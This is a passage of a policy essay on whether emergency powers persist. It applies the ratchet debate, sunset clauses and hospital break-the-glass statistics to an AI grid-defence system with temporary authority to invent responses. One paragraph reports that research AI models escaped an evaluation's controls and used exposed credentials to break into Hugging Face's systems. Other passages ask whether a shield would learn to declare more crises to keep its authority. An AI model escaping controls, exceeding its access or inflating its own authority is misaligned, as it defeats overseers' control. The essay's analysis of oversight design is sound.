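Vermeule argues that fear, urgency and uncertainty help the executive's opponents as well as the executive, so legislators may grant too little power as easily as too much. He acknowledges that some of the executive's requests were opening bids, and three laws are a small sample. The bargaining also did more to limit which powers the executive received than how long it kept them. House Republicans insisted on expiry dates for many of the Patriot Act's more controversial provisions, but after several extensions Congress changed those provisions slightly and made most of them permanent.

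A ratchet doesn't require foolish citizens. Someone can reasonably accept an emergency power, knowing it may never go away, because the attack seems worse. Years later, most voters have stopped paying attention, but the agency and its contractors have not. The complaint that a ratchet assumes foolish citizens is therefore a good objection to a theory of mass panic, but it does little to weaken the part of Higgs's account in which small groups with a lot to lose keep defending a power after the public, with only a little at stake, has lost interest.

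Posner and Vermeule also think that long-term changes in technology and demography explain the growth of executive power more plausibly than repeated emergencies do. They add that believers in the ratchet ignore a possible trend in the other direction, the growth of individual rights, though they don't think that trend would be a ratchet either. Their objection about long-term causes has held up best. Swedish spending grew enormously in peacetime, and American sanctions emergencies multiplied because presidents came to like sanctions. The objection applies even more strongly to AI shields. If attacks become faster every year, operators will probably delegate more decisions to machines whether or not anyone declares a crisis, and only an increase in delegation beyond that would count as a ratchet.

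Posner and Vermeule observe that persistence is not always bad, because ratchets prevent a return to the status quo but sometimes the status quo should change. Tushnet (2004), in *Issues of Method in Analyzing the Policy Response to Emergencies*, agreed with them that the evidence for ratchets was weak, but he was more suspicious of what emergencies allow. In his view, officials often want more control over the population long before an attack, and the emergency weakens the opposition that had held them back. They may then exaggerate the threat to keep support for measures they already preferred. This is close to Higgs's point about the Patriot Act, and it applies even if the powers are temporary.

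Posner and Vermeule (2004), in *Emergencies and Political Change*, accepted most of this and highlighted a useful distinction of Tushnet's. An emergency can give officials new information, or it can loosen the constraints on them. The attacks of 11 September revealed that some airline security procedures were based on the false assumption that hijackers would not kill themselves and could not fly the plane. Officials who tightened security for that reason were acting on new information. An official who had always valued civil liberties less than most Americans did, and who could now get a law passed, was only taking advantage of looser constraints.

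But Posner and Vermeule think such opportunities often lead to good results. They credit the Civil War with the emancipation of the slaves, the Great Depression with social security and labour regulation, and the Second World War with bringing women into essential industries. They see no reason to expect politicians to be more cynical in emergencies than at other times. Higgs regards the New Deal as a classic case of government doing harm with good intentions, so part of the dispute is about what governments ought to do, which evidence on how long powers last can't settle. Neither their list of good outcomes nor Higgs's list of bad ones establishes whether lasting emergency measures are usually good. Posner and Vermeule are right, though, that a power's survival doesn't prove that anyone should have removed it.

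### Slow decay and true ratchets

Authority can stay high for decades even if every emergency power eventually fades. A small model with invented numbers illustrates this, though authority doesn't really come in units.

Suppose that each crisis adds g units of authority. During the calm that follows, which lasts L years, authority decays at a rate of r a year, so that only the fraction e^(−rL) is left when the next crisis begins. If A(n) is the authority just before crisis number n, then

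A(n+1) = (A(n) + g) · e^(−rL)

If crises keep coming at the same interval, authority eventually stops rising from one crisis to the next. Setting A(n+1) equal to A(n) gives the level at which it settles:

A = g · e^(−rL) / (1 − e^(−rL))

If g = 10 and r = 0.5, about 39% of the remaining authority disappears in each calm year. Authority just before each crisis then settles at about 1.6 units if crises come every four years, and about 15 if they come every year. Crises four times as frequent leave nearly ten times as much authority in place, because each one arrives before the effects of the last have faded. None of this authority is permanent, since it would all fade if the crises stopped.

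In a true ratchet, part of each addition never decays. Suppose that a tenth of each addition, or one unit, is permanent and that crises come every four years. The permanent total then grows without limit. After 15 crises, or 60 years, authority just before the next crisis would be about 16 units, slightly more than yearly crises produced without a permanent part, and it would still be rising.

The two processes are hard to tell apart during a run of crises, because authority rises in both, but they differ clearly in a long calm. With these numbers, eight years without a crisis would remove 98% of the authority that decays and none of the authority that doesn't. A historian who sees a government's powers grow through two wars and a depression, with little calm between them, can't easily tell which process is at work.

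The model's least realistic assumption is that r never changes. The causes Higgs describes would lower r over time, as agencies become established and people get used to them. If r fell from 0.5 to 0.25, yearly crises would leave about 35 units in place instead of 15.

For an AI shield, the operator can choose some of these values directly. If synthesis authority expires when the crisis ends, r is extremely large for the authority itself. A looser trigger shortens L, because the shield enters a crisis more often. Promoting a response adds to the permanent part, because the response stays in the pre-verified library until an engineer removes it.

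### Testing the causes on AI shields

No AI defence system is publicly known to have the authority to invent new responses, so the comparison below is an inference from what Higgs and his critics found about governments and from ordinary facts about software and organisations.

Fear probably matters less than it does in politics, at least at first, because an operator could decide on synthesis authority in a quiet year, while designing the shield, rather than during an attack. Fear would matter more when the operator decides whether to extend that authority, because that decision may come soon after a blackout. A regulator frightened of the attackers might favour extending it, while one frightened of a machine that has just changed protection relay settings in a dozen substations might favour letting it lapse. Vermeule's findings are a reason not to assume that fear of the attackers always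 prevails.

A shield need have no career to protect and no budget to defend, and this removes one of Higgs's main causes from the machine. The people around it still have both. A vendor that has built a module for drafting new responses will want customers to switch it on, and after an attack it will have a product ready, just as the Department of Justice had its list of powers ready in 2001. The utility may have cut its night shift. A regulator's office may exist to supervise the programme. Together they would form something much like an iron triangle, with the difference that the vendor may also be the only party that understands how the system works. (A shield's designers could also give it a goal that it serves better with more authority, such as minimising outages. Whether such a system would act to keep its authority is a separate question, and the history of governments can't answer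 it.)

An AI defence system's mission could also change more easily than the War Finance Corporation's did in 1919, when the corporation needed people who knew how to finance exports. Software that drafts new responses to attackers could, with modest changes, draft responses to equipment faults, storms or electricity theft. Each use might be sensible on its own and would give another department a reason to keep the permission.

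Officials have their own reasons to keep emergency authority in place, because people tend to blame them more for a breach than for an excess of authority. Suppose, with invented figures, that each year there is a 1 in 200 chance of an attack that only synthesis authority could stop, and a 1 in 100 chance that the shield, using that authority, causes an outage by mistake. Either event would cost $100 million. The authority then prevents an expected loss of $500,000 a year and causes one of $1 million, so the operator should withdraw it. But suppose the responsible official would take all the blame for a breach after withdrawing the authority, and only a fifth of the blame for the shield's mistake, because the vendor and the engineers would share it. The official can then expect blame for $500,000 of losses a year after withdrawing the authority, but only $200,000 a year after keeping it,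 and so keeps it.

These shares could easily be different. The public might be much angrier about an outage that a machine caused by improvising than about one that foreign attackers caused, and then officials would give up the authority too early. The asymmetry is plausible for a power that works quietly and has never gone wrong in public, but it might reverse after one serious mistake.

Lost practice is a cause that Higgs does not discuss, though it resembles his point about people growing used to emergency programmes. When the shield handles a new kind of attack, the engineers get no practice at responding to it. After several years, few of them may have drafted a response under pressure, and some of those who could will have left. Withdrawing synthesis authority would then be dangerous even if granting it had been a mistake. This can happen without anyone acting out of selfishness or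 fear. In the model's terms, r falls a little with every crisis that the shield handles well. Regular drills without the shield would slow the loss, but a utility that adopted it partly to save on staff may not want to pay for them.

Beliefs could change in a similar way. Before the battery attack, the idea of a machine altering protection relays would have alarmed the grid's engineers. After response 201 has worked three times, letting the shield alter them in twenty substations instead of twelve would look like a small adjustment. Engineers would compare the next request with the response already admitted, not with the original library. An admitted response would therefore work somewhat like a court precedent, the most potent of the gains Higgs describes.

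Software also has some features that should make emergency authority easier to remove. The operator can issue synthesis authority as a digital credential that expires at a fixed time, so ending it doesn't require a vote or an official willing to take the risk of revoking it. A shield can also log each use of the authority, including the response it drafted, the evidence it had and the settings it changed.

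How much these features help depends on who controls them. Congress passes laws more easily than it repeals them, but even an urgent law needs the votes of two chambers. An administrator might extend a credential by changing one line in a file. Software therefore makes authority easier both to end and to extend, and an expiry date offers very little protection if one person can change it alone. Expiry also doesn't delete the responses the shield has drafted or retrain engineers who have forgotten how to manage without the shield. The log is useful only if someone outside the iron triangle reads it. Because a shield also produces much of the evidence about the threat, its operator may have an unusual advantage in arguing for the permission to be renewed.

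Of these causes, blame and lost practice seem the most likely to keep synthesis authority in place, because both can do so even when people are careful and do their jobs. Panic seems the least likely. Expiring credentials work well when authority stays because nobody remembers to remove it, but poorly when people have come to depend on it.

### Telling creep from learning

If persistence can be good, an operator needs to distinguish creep, in which authority stays because nobody removes it, from learning, in which it stays because the crisis revealed a real need. Tushnet's distinction between new information and loosened constraints suggests asking whether people would grant the retained power today, in calm conditions, on the evidence now available. Vermeule similarly judges emergency laws against a "rational legislature" that updates its view of the risk as evidence comes in and delegates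 power accordingly.

The operator has to apply the test to each retained power separately. The engineers learned from the battery attack that an attacker can make thousands of home batteries charge and discharge in step. This new information justifies adding synchronised batteries to the grid model. It may also justify keeping response 201, if it passes the same checks as the other 200. It gives much weaker support to keeping synthesis authority in force all year, because one attack outside the library is little evidence of how often such attacks will happen. It does not support opening a crisis whenever someone logs in at an unusual hour.

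A power's history can raise suspicion without settling whether the power is justified. If the vendor had been asking for authority over relays for five years before the attack, it may have merely used the attack as an opportunity to get it. But the new evidence may also have shown that the vendor was right. Similarly, Congress made most of the Patriot Act's expiring provisions permanent more than four years after the September 11 attacks, when it had more evidence and less reason to hurry. Their survival alone doesn't show whether legislators had learned that the powers worked or had got used to them.

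One practical way to run the test is to write the case for the power as a new request, without mentioning that it is already in force, and give it to reviewers who would judge any other proposal for the library. If they would want six months of testing for a response that an engineer proposed when there was no crisis, they should want the same for 201. Its one success is evidence, but only about the attack it faced that evening.

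Calm can also bias reviewers, though. Posner and Vermeule argue that fear is as likely to make people notice dangers they had ignored as to make them exaggerate, and a board that hasn't seen an attack for six years may underestimate the next one. Reviewers should therefore work from the record of the crisis and not from how safe they feel. The six quiet years may be partly due to synthesis authority preventing attacks, or there may have been no attacks to prevent, in which case those years provide almost no evidence about whether the authority works. The log can help reviewers tell which happened.

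Lost practice creates a harder problem, because a power can create the need that lets it pass the test. Reviewers might sincerely agree to grant synthesis authority today because the engineers can no longer respond without it. They should therefore also ask whether they would grant it to a utility whose engineers had stayed in practice. If they would, the operator has probably learned something about attacks. If they wouldn't, the operator may still have to keep the authority, but only until it has retrained its engineers.

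## Who declares the crisis, and how exceptions become routine

Reviewers can apply that test only after a crisis. Before a crisis, the trigger is the important part of the design, because a loose trigger can make synthesis authority nearly permanent even if every crisis ends on schedule.

### The parts of a trigger

The designer of a trigger has to choose what evidence it uses, who or what makes the decision, which powers it grants, over what area and for how long. In the battery attack, the evidence was a frequency swing that nothing in the library could stop, and the operator made the decision. The shield could then draft any new response, including one that changed protection relays. Nobody had set limits on the area or duration, so it could act in any number of substations until the operator declared the crisis over.

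The evidence should show that a new response is needed, not only that the grid is in danger. A frequency swing alone does not establish that an attack is new or too fast for engineers to handle. A better trigger would also require that no response in the library works and that damage will probably come before people can act. But the report that nothing in the library works usually comes from the shield itself. If the shield searches badly, it will report many false emergencies, so a separate program should repeat the search.

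A human who declares the crisis can weigh things that no sensor measures, such as a phone call from a neighbouring utility with the same problem, and someone has to answer for the decision. But people are slow, especially at night, and they may have their own reasons to want emergency powers. American presidents, for example, declare the emergencies that enlarge their own authority.

With a measured threshold, the system gains crisis authority automatically when a reading crosses a set value. This takes milliseconds and works the same way every time, and engineers can test it in advance on recordings of past disturbances. However, storms, broken sensors and faulty software updates can also push a reading past the value. An attacker who learns the value can cross it on purpose to provoke the system into inventing new responses. An operator who wants crises to start sooner may be able to lower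 the value with a single edit.

Requiring a human to confirm that the threshold has been crossed may combine the advantages of both, if false alarms are rare enough. Suppose a company has 50 sites, each with one false alarm every 100 days, and one duty engineer who reviews them all. The engineer gets a request every two days, or about 180 a year. If a real attack of this kind comes once in five years, there are about 900 false requests for each real one. After the first few hundred, the engineer will probably stop looking closely. If the engineer would be blamed more for refusing a real request than for approving a false one, they will get used to approving, and the human check will add little except delay.

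One alternative is for the authority to start as soon as the threshold is crossed but lapse after ten minutes unless a person extends it, much like the time limits in Yazdinejad and colleagues' autonomy envelope. The authority would then end if the engineer wasn't paying attention. Ten minutes is still long enough to do damage, since the shield deployed response 201 within one minute, so the shield should have narrower powers before anyone confirms than it has afterwards.

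### The Army's risk continuum

The US Army is working out how much risk AI agents should be allowed to take without a human, and whether the answer should change in wartime. On 27 April 2026 it brought executives from 14 technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, to the Pentagon for a half-day exercise, according to the U.S. Army's *Army convenes industry leaders for AI tabletop exercise focused on cyber defense* (2026). Breaking Defense's *Army plans fast follow-up to AI cyber wargame with industry* describes the scenario, set in 2027, in which a crisis in the Indo-Pacific has grown into a cyber war against American military networks. The enemy uses AI to launch repeated salvos of attacks, each adapted to the Army's defences, arguably faster than people can respond.

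Each executive suggested how to handle these attacks, and officers and officials asked questions, but the exercise did not simulate the attacks in detail. The scenario assumed that attackers would outpace human defenders, so the exercise is not evidence that they will.

Brandon Pugh, the principal cyber adviser to the Army secretary, afterwards asked whether the level of human involvement should depend on the situation. Under heavy attack in a time of conflict, he said, "perhaps there's a different risk appetite than in normal peacetime." Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads Army Cyber Command, had told his staff that they probably needed to work out a "risk acceptance continuum" for AI agents. According to Axios' *Army turns to tech giants to map out AI cyber defenses*, he also told reporters that using AI only to augment people would leave the Army further behind than it believes,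 and participants discussed which processes could eventually run without people.

By August, the Army had more agents but had not publicly given them more authority. A task force set up in April was building agents for various cyber jobs, and the command had agents searching the Defense Department's network every day. But DefenseScoop's *Army cyber chief reveals AI task force building agents to ‘hunt’* quotes Eubank as saying, "We have not turned any agents loose to assume risk on their own behalf." At the same conference, Pugh described Project Griffin, which grew out of the exercise. AFCEA's *The Army Seeks Solutions To Respond Agentically to Cyber Threats* quotes him as saying its agents would respond to attacks with a human operator, "or perhaps in the future even autonomously." He acknowledged that this raised policy and legal questions, and expected to ask companies for proposals within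 days. Neither report mentions a finished continuum.

The Army has not proposed synthesis authority as such, and its continuum may cover only which existing actions an agent can take alone. But a continuum is in effect a trigger with many steps. It lets commanders reduce autonomy partway when the danger eases, but it also makes each increase small and therefore easy to justify, which is how the threshold route to permanence works.

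Pugh's example combines two conditions, heavy attack and a time of conflict, which would work differently as triggers. People outside the cyber command decide whether the country is at war, and everyone can see the result. The command counts attacks largely with its own sensors and chooses what to count. War is therefore harder to declare for convenience, but it can last for years, and the legal emergency may last even longer. Truman's emergency over Korea outlasted the fighting by more than two decades.

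### If the attack never stops

A more basic problem with a trigger based on attack alone is that it would always be met if attacks were continuous. OpenAI's *Defense Factory playbook*, a guide to defending organisations with AI agents, warns that agents act faster than people and that "Human-only response cannot keep pace." It recommends a continuous operation in which agents look for weaknesses, test whether an attacker could exploit them, identify who is responsible for the affected system and prepare a repair.

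If an AI defence system has emergency authority whenever its network is under attack, and the attacks never stop, that authority would be permanent from its first day without anyone having to vote to renew it. Some operators may already be close to this situation, because attackers probe large networks all the time.

OpenAI has an interest in this account of the threat, since it sells models that can do the defensive work. But it also has direct experience, because in July 2026 its own research models escaped the controls on an evaluation. They used exposed credentials and combined several weaknesses to break into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

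Even if OpenAI is right about the threat, its playbook does not recommend that agents deploy whatever they invent. People review each repair and authorise its deployment, and an agent then retests the result. In one of its examples, the company Ramp used agents to fix about 100 issues in six days, while humans reviewed the changes. Continuous attacks are a good reason to find flaws, check responses and add to the library every day. They would justify continuous improvisation only if they were also constantly new and too fast for people to handle.

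Someone who believes they are should ask for synthesis authority as a standing power and defend it under ordinary standards, so that reviewers can judge it as a permanent measure. A crisis trigger that never switches off would grant the same authority without anyone having to make that case.

An operator who wants the authority to be temporary needs to tie it to a condition that ends. For a power grid, the trigger could be that the frequency is outside its safe limits and every response in the library has failed. The authority could then end when the grid has been stable for an hour or when engineers have taken over, whichever comes first, even if the attackers are still somewhere in the network.

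### Breaking the glass in hospitals

Hospitals have long used emergency exceptions in software. Their electronic record systems limit which staff can read which patients' records, but refusing access to a doctor who needs it could kill someone, so many systems have a "break-the-glass" function. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* (Yeng, Nweke and colleagues, 2021) also calls this self-authorisation, because staff use it to give themselves access. The person who wants access decides whether the situation is exceptional, and someone is supposed to check for abuse later.

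Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined logs from a Norwegian record system and found exceptions "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions." In March 2006, staff in Central Norway used the system's main exception more than 295,000 times. About 43% of the 12,258 users used it at least once, opening the records of about 54% of the 99,352 patients.

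Two estimates differ on how often staff opened records by exception, but both put it at one access in six or more. Haigh, Payne and Epstein (2007), in *Review of the ACSAC, the Annual Security Applications Conference*, noted from the talk that the share was about 25% and that exceptions were concentrated in certain wards. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis on access to patient records, gives 17%, citing Rostad's later work.

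Most of these exceptions were not emergencies. The Norwegian system had two ways around its ordinary rules. One was a general exception for lawful, normal access that the rules had failed to allow, and it had become routine. The other was for real emergencies, and staff used it for only 67 patients, or 0.07%. (Hystad gives 67 as the number of uses, but his percentages fit a count of patients much better.)

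The cause was that the rules tied access to a staff member's role and department, while patients moved between departments and their diagnoses changed. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), Rostad's doctoral thesis, concludes that care is often too unpredictable for strict rules and that access should follow the course of a patient's treatment. Meanwhile, staff adjusted to the exceptions. Hystad cites a study at Rikshospitalet, a hospital in Oslo, in which a third of the most frequent users did not deliberately choose the reason they gave for access. In interviews with 17 heavy users, about half called the exception irritating, and the other half said you get used to it.

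Norway then changed its rules in roughly the direction Rostad recommended. In October 2012, Sørlandet Hospital in southern Norway switched to a system that opens a record when someone has made a decision about the patient's care, such as a referral or a planned appointment. Hystad counted the exceptions there in August and September 2013, almost a year later:

| Reason given | Uses in two months |
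|---|---|
| Internal control and quality assurance | 10,031 |
| Enquiry from the patient's clinician | 6,733 |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 |
| Documents for public bodies, legal bodies and insurers | 4,375 |
| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 |
| Emergency access | 180 |
| All other reasons | 4,323 |
| Total | 33,577 |

Emergencies again made up only a small share, about 0.5%. Secretaries averaged about 20 exceptions each over the two months, while senior doctors averaged fewer than eight. When Hystad asked a panel of staff about their main difficulties, their top answer was the lack of rules that matched their actual reasons for opening a record.

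The change may still have helped. The totals work out to about 24 exceptions per user per month in Central Norway in 2006 and 2.6 at Sørlandet in 2013. But these were different hospitals, and their different software may have counted exceptions differently. Sørlandet had also given staff wider ordinary access than it first intended, partly because staff found frequent exceptions cumbersome. Looser rules may therefore explain some of the difference.

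The numbers won't carry over to AI shields, because reading a record takes a few clicks and changes nothing in it, whereas a new response can black out a neighbourhood. Hospitals also allow access when in doubt, while most safety-critical systems refuse it. But an operator whose library doesn't fit its ordinary work would face a similar temptation. If the library has no good response to ice storms or failing transformers, declaring a crisis becomes the easiest way to deal with them, and after a few winters people may stop thinking of it as an exception.

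The Norwegian figures are also partly encouraging. The emergency function stayed rare in both places, probably because staff had an easier exception for everyday problems. An operator could similarly give engineers a quick way to get a new response approved in normal times, so that nobody needs a crisis to get one.

The operator could also separate exceptions it can foresee from those it can't, as *Regulating Exceptions in Healthcare Using Policy Spaces* (2008) proposes for hospitals. A shield might have some fully verified responses, such as splitting the grid into islands, that are so drastic it may use them only in a crisis. Synthesis authority would then be a last resort for attacks that neither the ordinary library nor these reserved responses can stop.

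### How long authority stays open

Even a well-designed trigger will sometimes open by mistake, and the effect of those mistakes is easy to underestimate. Let λ be the average number of triggers per day, and let T be the number of days that each one keeps authority open. Suppose that triggers arrive at random and that a new one restarts the clock. Authority is then closed at a given moment only if no trigger arrived during the previous T days. The probability of that is e^(−λT), so

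fraction of time open = 1 − e^(−λT)

The company in the earlier example has 50 sites, each with one false trigger every 100 days. If each trigger opens authority for seven days only at the site where it occurred, then λT = 0.01 × 7 = 0.07, and each site has open authority about 7% of the time. If a trigger at any site opens authority everywhere for seven days, λ is 50 times as large, λT = 3.5, and false triggers alone keep authority open about 97% of the time.

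Shorter windows also make a large difference:

| Length of window | Opens at every site | Opens only at its own site |
|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 97% | 7% |
| 1 day | 39% | 1% |
| 1 hour | 2% | 0.04% |

With seven-day windows across the whole company, authority stays open for an average of 64 days at a stretch, then closes for about two. Nobody has approved more than a week at a time, but new triggers keep extending the windows before they end. If triggers could not extend an open window, authority would still be open 78% of the time.

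Rare but long crises can leave authority open as much as frequent short ones, because the result depends only on λ multiplied by T. A seven-day window every 100 days has the same effect as a seven-year war every 100 years. This matters for a scheme like the Army's, in which a state of conflict might determine how much autonomy agents have.

In the model, sites trigger independently. A storm or a bad software update might set off many at once, so their windows would overlap and the company-wide figure would be lower. If all 50 sites always triggered together, it would be 7%. But an attacker could space out false triggers to keep the authority open.

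These numbers strongly support local scope, but it is hard to achieve on a power grid. Frequency is nearly the same throughout a connected grid, so a swing would cross the threshold at every site at once. A local trigger therefore needs local evidence, such as batteries in one neighbourhood switching in step. Local scope can also be too narrow for a coordinated attack, since response 201 had to work in a dozen substations. The operator could require separate evidence for each additional substation, or a person's approval to extend the response beyond the first few.

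Short windows have fewer drawbacks, because synthesis authority exists for attacks that are too fast for people and needs to last only until people can take over. That may take an hour or a night, but the need for speed seems unlikely to justify a week. If the attack changes and again becomes too fast for the engineers, it can trigger a new window, which the operator should record as a separate use.

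Someone or something other than the shield should decide whether the trigger has fired. If a shield is trained to prevent outages and prevents more of them when it can improvise, it may learn to classify more events as crises. The decision should therefore rest partly on sensors that the shield can't alter and on people who don't work for its vendor. *Heart disease severity level identification system on Hyperledger consortium network* proposes a system for medical records in which a separate emergency team sets when access starts and ends, but it offers no evidence that such a team would be fast enough for a grid.

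Local scope limits crisis authority more than a good human check does. If people rejected nine out of ten false triggers, company-wide authority with seven-day windows would still be active about 30% of the time. With local scope and no human check, authority would be active 7% of the time at each site. With both, that would fall to about 0.7%.

Finally, the operator should publish how often it uses emergency authority, because a rising count is an early sign that the trigger has loosened or that the library no longer fits the work. The count has to include the hours of open authority at each site. In the example with company-wide windows, authority opens only five or six times a year but is open for 354 days. The operator should also publish the reasons, since 30 openings because of ice storms would show a need for better storm responses, while 30 new attacks might justify more authority.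 Some details could help attackers and would have to wait, but attackers would learn little from totals published a few months late. Setting a limit in advance would also help. For example, after three false openings at a site in one year, authority there could stay closed until engineers have fixed the trigger. The site would then have no synthesis authority if a real attack came during the repair, so the limit makes sense only where the library has a safe fallback.

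## Sunset clauses and what happens at renewal

A short window limits each use of synthesis authority, but not how many years the operator can keep opening windows. A sunset clause can limit that by giving the whole arrangement an end date. If the date is 31 March, for example, no trigger can open synthesis authority after that day unless someone has renewed the arrangement. Legislatures have used sunset clauses for centuries, and the powers they cover have often continued past their end dates.

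### Reversing the default

A law with a sunset clause ends if the legislature does nothing, while an ordinary law stays in force. Legislatures often do nothing, and Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, argues that sunset clauses make good use of this inaction.

In the United States, a sunset also changes how many votes it takes to end a power. To take a permanent power away from a president, Congress has to pass a new law, which the president will almost certainly veto, and overriding the veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A temporary power expires unless both chambers vote to renew it. Because ending debate in the Senate usually takes 60 of the 100 votes, 41 senators may be enough to block renewal.

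Congress can also attach conditions to a renewal. Lauenroth gives the hypothetical example of the 2001 authorisation to use force after the September 11 attacks. If it had come up for renewal, Congress could have added a ban on using it for military action in Iran. The president cannot strike out a single clause, so he would have had to accept the ban or lose the whole authorisation.

Congress's 2001 authorisation of military force had no sunset clause, apparently because members trusted its narrow wording and their ability to revisit it later. According to Lauenroth, presidents have since invoked it nearly 40 times, in countries including Niger, Somalia and Yemen. They also used it against Islamic State, which most scholars thought it did not cover. In 2020 the Trump administration cited the 2002 authorisation for the war in Iraq to justify killing an Iranian general. Lauenroth concludes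 that a time limit restrains a power far better than a limit on its purpose, because presidents can stretch the purpose by interpretation.

This is a good argument for giving an AI shield's authority an end date as well as a narrow trigger. But nobody knows what Congress would have done if these authorisations had come up for renewal. The campaign against Islamic State had wide support, so Congress might well have renewed the 2001 authorisation in broader terms.

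A sunset clause only forces a decision about whether to renew a power. It will correct a mistake if circumstances have changed since the power began, if the people deciding have information they lacked originally, and if they are willing to refuse. The National Emergencies Act, for example, lets presidents renew their own emergencies, so the person deciding rarely has a reason to refuse. If each condition held 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three would hold at only about a third of renewals.

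### Berman's paradox

*The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (Berman 2013) argues that sunsets help entrench the laws they are supposed to limit. The usual case for sunsets is that they let legislators reconsider a security law once the atmosphere of crisis has passed. In Berman's account, American counterterrorism sunsets have not led to this reconsideration.

One reason is that supporters of sunsets misjudge how the world will change before the expiry date. Terrorism, for instance, has no clear end. Four years after an attack, the threat may look much the same, and a legislator who lets a power lapse still risks blame for the next attack. The other reason is the president's outsized role in counterterrorism policy. Much of what Congress knows about the threat comes from agencies that want to keep the power.

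Berman also argues that a sunset makes an overbroad law easier to pass, because legislators who worry that the law goes too far can insist on a sunset and then vote for it. If renewal doesn't correct the law later, the sunset has helped to make it permanent.

Simple arithmetic shows when this would happen. Suppose a law would pass with probability p if it were permanent and with a higher probability s if it had a sunset, and that the legislature renews it with probability q at each expiry date. After k expiry dates, the sunset has made the law more likely to be in force if

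s · q^k > p

Take some invented values: p = 0.4, s = 0.8 and q = 0.9. The inequality then holds through six renewals. If the law expires every four years, 28 years pass before the sunset has made the law less likely to be in force. If the legislature refuses half the time, so that q = 0.5, the sunset evens the odds at the first expiry and reduces them at the second. (The model leaves out the chance that legislators narrow the law at renewal, which counts in favour of sunsets, and the chance that they repeal a permanent law, which counts against them.)

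Lauenroth disputes that s is higher than p. He says critics mistake correlation for cause, and legislators do tend to attach sunsets to controversial laws that might have passed anyway. The Patriot Act passed the Senate 98 to 1, so its sunsets can hardly have affected whether it passed, though they may have made members more willing to accept its broader provisions.

*Sunset Clauses and Post-Legislative Scrutiny* (Molloy, Mousmouti and De Vrieze, 2022), a study for the Westminster Foundation for Democracy, contains some evidence for Berman's view. It describes sunsets as a way to get contentious bills through parliament, and borrows the phrase "spoonful of sugar" from a paper on Australia's anti-terrorism laws. It also gives an example from taxation. President George W. Bush's first tax cut passed in 2001 with an end date in 2010, and its backers began trying to remove the date almost immediately.

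Berman's paradox could be a bigger problem for an AI shield than it was for the Patriot Act. A regulator considering synthesis authority in a quiet year is under little pressure to approve it, so p may be low. The same regulator might agree to a one-winter trial, which would make s much higher. Whether the sunset helps would then depend almost entirely on how often the regulator refuses to renew.

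### British and American renewals

In Britain, a minister usually renews an anti-terrorism power by laying an order before Parliament, and both Houses must approve it. Members generally cannot amend the order, so they lack the bargaining power that Lauenroth sees in Congress.

Few members of the UK Parliament have taken part in debates on renewing counter-terrorism powers. The University of Birmingham's *Sunset Clauses* reports that in 2003 four members of the House of Lords, including the minister proposing renewal, spoke on whether to renew a power to detain foreign terrorism suspects indefinitely. In 2006, when the House of Commons had 646 seats, 13 MPs attended the first debate on renewing the law behind control orders, which let the government restrict suspects without a criminal conviction.

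In 2016 the government asked for another five years of the measures that had replaced control orders. A Commons committee debated the request for 32 minutes. The full House then approved it without debate on 31 October, according to PSA Parliaments' *Sunset Clauses in Anti-Terrorism Laws*.

The members who did attend complained that they had too little information. In a 2009 debate on detention before charge, Baroness Neville-Jones said that a "short and incomplete debate" with no information about the current threat was not enough for her to support a change. In 2016 Richard Arkless, a new MP, had expected to be told how the measures had worked over the past five years, but was not.

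An empty chamber does not prove that a power should have lapsed. PSA Parliaments points out that the home secretary had imposed six new measures in the previous three months, so the government evidently found them useful, but Parliament had little means of judging whether they were useful. Indefinite detention ended after Britain's highest court ruled in December 2004 that it violated human rights, not because Parliament refused to renew it. Parliament replaced it with control orders a few months after the ruling.

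In the United States, 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress briefly extended the deadline and then, in March 2006, made 14 of the provisions permanent. The other two covered roving wiretaps, which follow a person from one phone to another, and orders for business records. Congress gave these two a new expiry date, along with a 2004 provision on surveillance of suspected terrorists with no known link to a group. It kept extending all three until March 2020, when they lapsed because the House, the Senate and President Trump could not agree on changes. Agencies could still use them for investigations that had begun before the deadline.

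The most important reform came in 2015, when Congress ended the National Security Agency's bulk collection of Americans' phone records under the business-records provision. The approaching deadline gave Congress a reason to act, but the public had already learned of the programme from a leak by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency, rather than through the renewal process.

If the people who decide can remove a sunset clause at the first renewal, as Congress did for 14 of the 16 provisions, the clause guarantees only one review.

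### Section 702 in 2026

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the best recent test, because this time Congress refused to renew it. The section lets American intelligence agencies collect the communications of foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target. The agencies had about 350,000 targets in 2025. When a target communicates with an American, they collect the American's messages too, and the FBI can search the collection for Americans' communications without a warrant.

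Congress created the Section 702 power in 2008 and has kept an expiry date on it through several renewals. Lauenroth sees these renewals as evidence that sunsets produce real public debate. Before the 2024 renewal, many people were alarmed about misuse by FBI staff, and Congress wrote the bureau's internal approval procedures for searching Americans' data into law. *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026), an article on the community news site anoni.net, reports that the FBI's own count of these searches fell from 119,383 in 2022 to 7,413 in 2025.

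The 2024 renewal was due to expire on 20 April 2026. Trump wanted to extend it for 18 months without changes, while members of both parties wanted to require the FBI to get a warrant before searching for Americans. Early on 17 April, House leaders tried a five-year extension with some revisions and then the 18-month one. Both failed, and the Los Angeles Times' *Senate extends surveillance powers until April 30 after longer renewal collapsed* (2026) reports that about 20 Republicans joined most Democrats in blocking the second. The House then passed a 10-day extension, and the Senate agreed later that day.

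On 30 April Congress passed a second stopgap of about six weeks, by 261 votes to 111 in the House (KIOS's *With no deal on reforms, Congress passes stopgap plan* (2026)). A three-year deal with moderate reforms then seemed possible. But in early June Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing regulator known for attacking the president's perceived enemies, as acting director of national intelligence. According to Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026), Democrats refused to renew Section 702 while Pulte was Trump's pick, because they feared he would use it as a weapon. The House rejected a final short extension by 218 votes to 198, and Section 702 lapsed on 12 June.

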